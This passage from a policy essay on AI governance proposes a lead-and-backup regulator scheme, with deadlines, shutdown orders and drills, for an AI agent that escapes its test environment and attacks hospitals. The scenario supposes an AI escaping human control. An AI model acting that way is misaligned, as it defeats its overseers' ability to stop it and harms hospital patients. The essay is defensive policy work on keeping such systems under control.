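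Another difficulty is that strict agreements attract fewer members, so broad ones tend to demand less. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Separate agreements let a powerful country accept some duties and refuse others. For example, the United States and China might both join an agreement to warn other countries about escaped AI agents, even if neither would accept foreign inspectors.

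Supporters of decentralisation also hope that separate bodies will organise themselves. This happened in trade, where a general agreement and many smaller ones eventually came together in the World Trade Organization, but it took decades. Cihon and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring whether AI bodies conflict, coordinate and fill gaps. Whether they fill gaps matters most here, and the results since 2020 are mixed. The EU's AI Office has gained real powers, yet no AI body has a duty to warn Indonesia. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be an improvement, but a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

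In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick predicted that several institutions would govern AI, because the problems are too varied, the organisations involved too different and world politics too complicated for one global body. Google's *A Collaborative Approach to AI Governance* quotes this view in support of a decentralised model, but Google's endorsement adds little because the company would have to answer to a strong central regulator if one existed. Events have so far matched the prediction. However, Klein and Patrick were forecasting what governments would build, so their being right doesn't show that those institutions will catch dangers.

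According to the summary in LawAI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, a 2025 book by Matthijs Maas, one of Cihon's co-authors, he wants institutions to be effective, coherent and resilient, and he warns that many designs are too static. AI's uses will change, AI will alter international law, and the relations between institutions will shift. Two regulators who divide duties therefore need a date for reviewing that division, since a deadline that is short enough for today's agents may be too long for next year's.

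Chesterman praises Maas's book but thinks it neglects power. Maas often writes about what "we" should do (Chesterman counted more than 400 uses of the word) but doesn't explain why those with power would do it. A few companies decide what to build, which safeguards to include, and when to release it. States control markets and the supply of chips, but their policies can change quickly. In January 2025, for example, the United States adopted export controls on some advanced models, which the next administration declined to enforce.

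The events of September 2026 support Chesterman. The British institute had the skill to act as a second tester, but it lost access to new models when the White House objected. A backup therefore needs leverage that neither the developer nor its home government can easily remove, such as control over a large market. This narrows the choice of bodies, but design still matters. The EU had a large market throughout the Volkswagen affair but gained little from it, because its rules let only one authority act on each car.

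Chesterman also argues that major changes to international institutions require a crisis, as when the First World War led to the League of Nations, although he accepts that governments acted quickly to protect the ozone layer. If he is right, governments should agree on the details of a lead and backup arrangement before a crisis, so that they have a workable plan when one makes them willing to adopt it.

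### A lead and a backup for the escaped agent

In the German version of the example, the AI Office is the natural lead because it already has powers over developers. The German cybersecurity agency would make a good backup because it hears from hospitals directly and cares most about protecting them. The law would need to be changed to make clear that the research exemption ends when an agent leaves its test environment. It would also need to let the German agency order any developer that does business in Germany to shut down an escaped agent and preserve its logs.

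The British and American institutes could advise both bodies, but adding them to the line of command would give everyone more colleagues to rely on instead of acting themselves. The times below are illustrative and assume that the agent could no longer be recalled after about 12 hours.

| Time since the developer found the escape | AI Office (lead) | German cybersecurity agency (backup) |
|---|---|---|
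| Within 1 hour | Receives notice and confirms it | Receives the same notice, confirms it and starts its own assessment |
| By hour 6 | Orders a shutdown, or signs a reasoned decision that none is necessary | Collects evidence from hospitals and cloud companies and writes down its own conclusion |
| Hour 6, if the lead has done neither | Must explain the delay to the European Parliament | Must make its own decision by hour 8 |
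| At any time | Can order a temporary shutdown | Can do the same if its own evidence shows serious danger |
| Within 7 days | Takes part in an outside review | Takes part in an outside review, which confirms any order or lets it lapse |

The deadline prevents each body from waiting for the other, as several did at Stafford Hospital according to the Francis inquiry. The US Clean Water Act has a similar rule. When the federal Environmental Protection Agency finds that a polluter has broken a state permit, it can notify the polluter and the state. If the state hasn't begun suitable enforcement within 30 days, the agency "shall" step in. But federal appeals courts have held that the agency can still choose not to, so a backup can fail to act without breaking the law. For the escaped agent, the law should let a victim ask a court to enforce the backup's duty.

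The latest deadline for the lead is the time until the harm becomes irreversible minus the time the backup needs after the lead fails. If the harm becomes irreversible after 12 hours and the backup starts only when the lead fails, then needs eight hours, the lead can have at most four. If the backup starts at once and needs only two hours after the lead fails, the lead can have up to ten, and a deadline at hour 6 leaves a margin for mistakes. Any such deadline is too slow for an agent that spreads in minutes. Stopping that agent requires an automatic shutdown at the developer, which regulators would need to test in advance.

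The lead may also be tempted to miss the deadline on unpopular decisions so that the backup takes the blame. The duty to explain each delay in public is meant to discourage this. The deadline should keep running even if officials say they are "looking into it."

Sending notice to both bodies deals with warnings that get stuck, like the one OpenAI e-mailed to Services Australia. American inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies, already report to both their agency's head and Congress, according to Government Executive. Double notice doesn't help if the developer's report is wrong, or if each office assumes the other has read it. The two bodies should therefore confirm receipt to each other as well as to the developer, and a missing confirmation should lead to a phone call.

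The backup may use the lead's raw evidence but not its conclusion. Otherwise it might free-ride on the lead's work. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes a model of lawmaking in which reviewers free-ride this way, and several reviewers can do worse than a single decision-maker. The appeals court that hears disputes between the two American financial regulators is a partial precedent, since it owes neither of them deference. The rule is easy to evade, because officials who know each other will discuss their cases. It helps to make the backup record its conclusion before it sees the lead's, and to have an auditor later check how often the two conclusions differ.

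Having its own information protects the backup against a developer that reports late or leaves something out. Political scientists distinguish "police patrols", in which an overseer inspects regularly, from "fire alarms", in which outsiders complain when something goes wrong. Congress uses both to oversee American agencies. The AI Office could rely mainly on patrols of developers, while hospitals, cloud companies and whistleblowers raised alarms with the German agency. Alarms fail if outsiders don't recognise the problem, and a hospital may see only a strange login. The German agency would have to teach hospitals what an intrusion by an AI agent looks like and update the advice as agents change.

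Because the backup can act alone, its evidence can lead to a decision, unlike the evidence that the European Commission's research centre had about diesel cars. California's refusal to certify Volkswagen's new models showed how useful this power can be. The risks are false alarms and conflicting orders. The seven-day limit reduces the harm from false alarms. If orders conflict, the one that keeps the agent switched off should prevail until a court decides. The developer should preserve the evidence in a sealed copy, even if it must delete the stolen records from its working systems.

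Exercises are necessary because the bodies might otherwise first use the hand-over in a real emergency. US nuclear power plants must practise their emergency plans with state and local authorities every two years. For AI, the organisers could send both bodies a realistic report of an escape and secretly tell the lead's duty officer to do nothing. The exercise would show whether the backup acts at hour 6 or keeps waiting.

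A few successful exercises are only weak evidence that the backup is reliable. If it passed ten such exercises in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at the usual 95% confidence level), and even after 30 passes the rate could be almost 10%. Exercises may also lead staff to hesitate when the lead's silence is real, because they suspect another test. They should therefore have orders to treat every report as genuine until the organisers call a halt.

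The Indonesian version is harder to fix. Only the United States has clear authority over the developer, so the lead would have to be American. Congress would need to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or another body the power to order a shutdown. Indonesia's cybersecurity agency could be the backup for protecting hospitals and blocking the agent's traffic at home, but it could not make the developer switch the agent off. The AI Office could do more if EU law treated an escape anywhere as a failure to control risk by a company that sells in Europe. It could then protect Indonesians too by threatening to close the European market to the developer, although European officials might hesitate to do so when none of the victims were European.
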